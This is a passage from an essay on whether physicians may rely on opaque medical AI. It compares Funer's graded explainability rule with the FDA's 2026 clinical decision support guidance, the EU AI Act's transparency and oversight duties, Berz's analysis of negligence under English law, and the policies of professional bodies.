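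Funer's exception for cases without an alternative does not clearly help the physician, because she can use her own judgement instead. If her judgement does not count as an alternative because it is less accurate, the exception covers every case in which an opaque system outperforms physicians. His rule would then hardly differ from London's case for accuracy.

The rule works better if it treats danger and values separately. More dangerous decisions call for stronger evidence that the system is right about patients like this one, while decisions that depend more on values call for more openness about the aims behind a recommendation. Nearly everyone in the cyclist's position would want the operation if they were bleeding and not otherwise, so the surgeon may follow the system if the evidence is strong enough. She should use whatever time she has to look for signs that he is an exception,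 such as a drug that slows his pulse. The ferry captain's case is different because the system's accuracy, however high, would not show what he wants.

Funer could reply that grave decisions usually involve values too. The cyclist might carry a card refusing blood transfusions, and the surgeon would have to respect it however accurate the system was. That possibility is a reason to check for a card, but an explanation of the system's output would not reveal one.

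### The American test of independent review

American law does not grade decisions in this way. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device, depending partly on whether clinicians can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The current version, issued on 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January.

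Exempt software must meet four criteria. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. Software that analyses medical images or signals generally fails another criterion, as the training organisation CITI Program notes. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the remaining criterion, that the software must be meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

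This resembles Funer's demand that a physician have reasons of her own. But if software fails the test, the FDA regulates it as a device rather than banning it, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. A manufacturer that cannot let physicians check the reasons for a recommendation can therefore seek to market its software as a device. Systems like DERM and the Swedish mammography software would count as devices in the United States however well their recommendations were explained, because they analyse images.

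Most of the information physicians should receive describes the system as a whole. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends stating the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and how the developers built and validated the algorithm. National Law Review also lists relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown. The watchmaker's oncologist could have nearly all of this and still be unable to say why his risk of relapse is 8%. It is debatable whether she could then review "the basis" for a recommendation.

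Urgency makes independent review harder. The FDA used to treat any software for time-critical decisions as ineligible for the exemption. National Law Review reports that the 2026 guidance drops most of that language, but that the FDA will consider time pressure and the degree of automation when judging whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. The cyclist's surgeon has only minutes to decide, so software supporting her decision would probably still be a device. Some of these details could have changed, because Cooley's commentary appeared between the two January versions of the guidance and other commentaries may also describe the earlier one.

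### The EU's AI Act

European law also regulates opaque medical software mainly through duties on manufacturers and hospitals. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that an AI medical device is "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most diagnostic AI tools fall into this category.

Article 13 of the Act requires manufacturers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Manufacturers must also document the system's general logic and main design choices, and hospitals must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A radiologist could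 interpret "nodule, 87%" and override it without knowing how a network arrived at the figure, so these articles do not clearly rule out opaque systems. Berz notes that the transparency rules often leave out clinicians and patients.

The Act's right to explanation generally does not cover medical devices. As adopted in 2024, Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. It applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, whereas medical devices are high-risk under Annex I. Annex III does include systems that triage emergency patients, so someone who waited too long because of such a system might have a claim. The hospital would then have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it might be able to do so without explaining the calculation.

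The EU's data protection law may also entitle patients to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that affect them. This right applies more clearly to a system that discharges patients by itself than to one whose output a physician only considers.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

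### Negligence when the system is better

Neither the FDA's test nor the AI Act settles whether a physician is liable when a patient is harmed. Berz examines this question under English law, where a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts and that stands up to logical scrutiny. Courts also consider how likely and serious the harm was and how burdensome it would have been to prevent.

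Berz argues that a system's better average record does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow it. A system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, and it may do worse for patients left out of its training data. She thinks doctors have a duty to use a system only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its scope, data and limits. A doctor who then decides against using it should have a reason beyond mere unease, such as the patient's refusal or a case outside the system's scope.

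Berz thinks a doctor has a duty to follow a particular output only if the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced it. NICE recommends DERM only as an option, so a dermatologist who prefers to read every photograph herself can do so without departing from its guidance.

Following a system can also be negligent. Berz imagines a clinician who stops investigating because an AI tool has not flagged a brain tumour, which then grows until the harm is irreversible. Relying on the tool would normally be reasonable if NICE had endorsed it, but might not be if the clinician used it outside its scope or ignored conflicting findings. Berz adds that when the consequences are grave, the lack of a visible rationale may itself create a duty to investigate further. In the case of the cyclist's surgeon, a court would presumably also weigh the danger of delay.

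Berz suggests that heat maps and feature rankings could satisfy her requirement of interpretability, but experiments with such explanations give little reason to think they help clinicians notice a wrong output. A court could decide that a doctor should have followed a system because a heat map made its output "interpretable", even though the map gave the doctor little useful information. Berz acknowledges that these tools can overwhelm people, and she would prefer displays that also show uncertainty and warn when a patient is unlike those in the training data.

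Berz's argument about records is stronger. English courts sometimes draw conclusions against a party that should have kept evidence and did not. In one case, an employer had failed to carry out required noise measurements, so the court took a more favourable view of the worker's evidence. Berz expects courts to reason similarly when a hospital fails to keep an AI system's outputs or a record of how the doctor weighed them, in which case the system's opacity would not protect the hospital. Her arguments concern how courts should extend existing law, and she does not cite a ruling on a doctor who followed or overrode a modern AI system.

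### How legal worries affect physicians

Physicians respond to the legal risks they perceive, which may differ from the real ones. Mansi and Riedl cite research in which doctors ordered extra tests and referred more patients to protect themselves, even though they often misjudged their risk. Changes in the law did little to change how they saw that risk.

Mansi and Riedl argue that fear of blame could lead physicians either to defer to an AI system or ignore it. They interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary program that recommends drugs. The physicians thought their own clinical judgement was the best protection for patients and themselves, but worried that they or their colleagues would defer to the program in a busy hospital. They were also unsure how their documentation should change.

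Ten interviews about an imaginary program cannot show how often either reaction occurs, but they are consistent with later interviews by Mansi and colleagues, in which some physicians said they would avoid AI outputs for legal reasons. If such worries are common, Berz's proposal has a practical advantage, because a doctor can more easily check whether NICE has endorsed a system than predict how a court would view an algorithm.

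### What professional bodies want

In June 2025 the American Medical Association, the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, adopted a policy calling for clinical AI tools to be explainable. The policy says that physicians should be able to access, interpret and act on the explanations, and that independent bodies, not the developer, should judge whether a tool is explainable. It is closer to Funer's position than the FDA's test is, but it is not law.

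The General Medical Council regulates doctors in Britain. According to Berz, its guidance is that doctors should adapt what they tell patients to the severity of the condition and the complexity of the decision. This rule is graded like Funer's, but it governs the conversation with the patient rather than the design of the software.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) want clinical judgement to take priority and AI systems to be traceable and explainable. But they also argue that a clinician who refuses a tool proven to reduce errors, and cannot justify refusing it, fails in her professional responsibility. They cite research in which clinicians too readily accepted AI outputs that agreed with their own judgement, and explanations did not meaningfully reduce the problem. Their case for explainability therefore has to rest more on accountability to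 patients than on catching errors.

### Where law and Funer part

For routine diagnosis, the law often requires more than Funer does. He would let a radiologist use an opaque system to read scans if it met quality standards and its developers had excluded undesirable biases. In the EU, the system's manufacturer will also have to document its design, and the hospital will have to monitor it and keep its logs. Patients in England must consent before DERM assesses a photograph, even though nobody disputes the aim. Berz would go further, since she thinks doctors have no duty to follow an output they cannot interpret, however narrow the question.

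Funer requires fuller explanations the more a decision depends on a patient's values, but neither the American test nor the EU's rules for medical devices do. A manufacturer could obtain approval for an opaque system that recommends for or against chemotherapy by showing that it is safe and performs well. The rules on consent partly fill this gap, because an English doctor must discuss the significant risks and the alternatives with the watchmaker whether or not the doctor used AI. It is unclear whether the doctor must also find out how the system weighed a longer life against numb fingers, which Funer's rule requires before the doctor adopts its recommendation.
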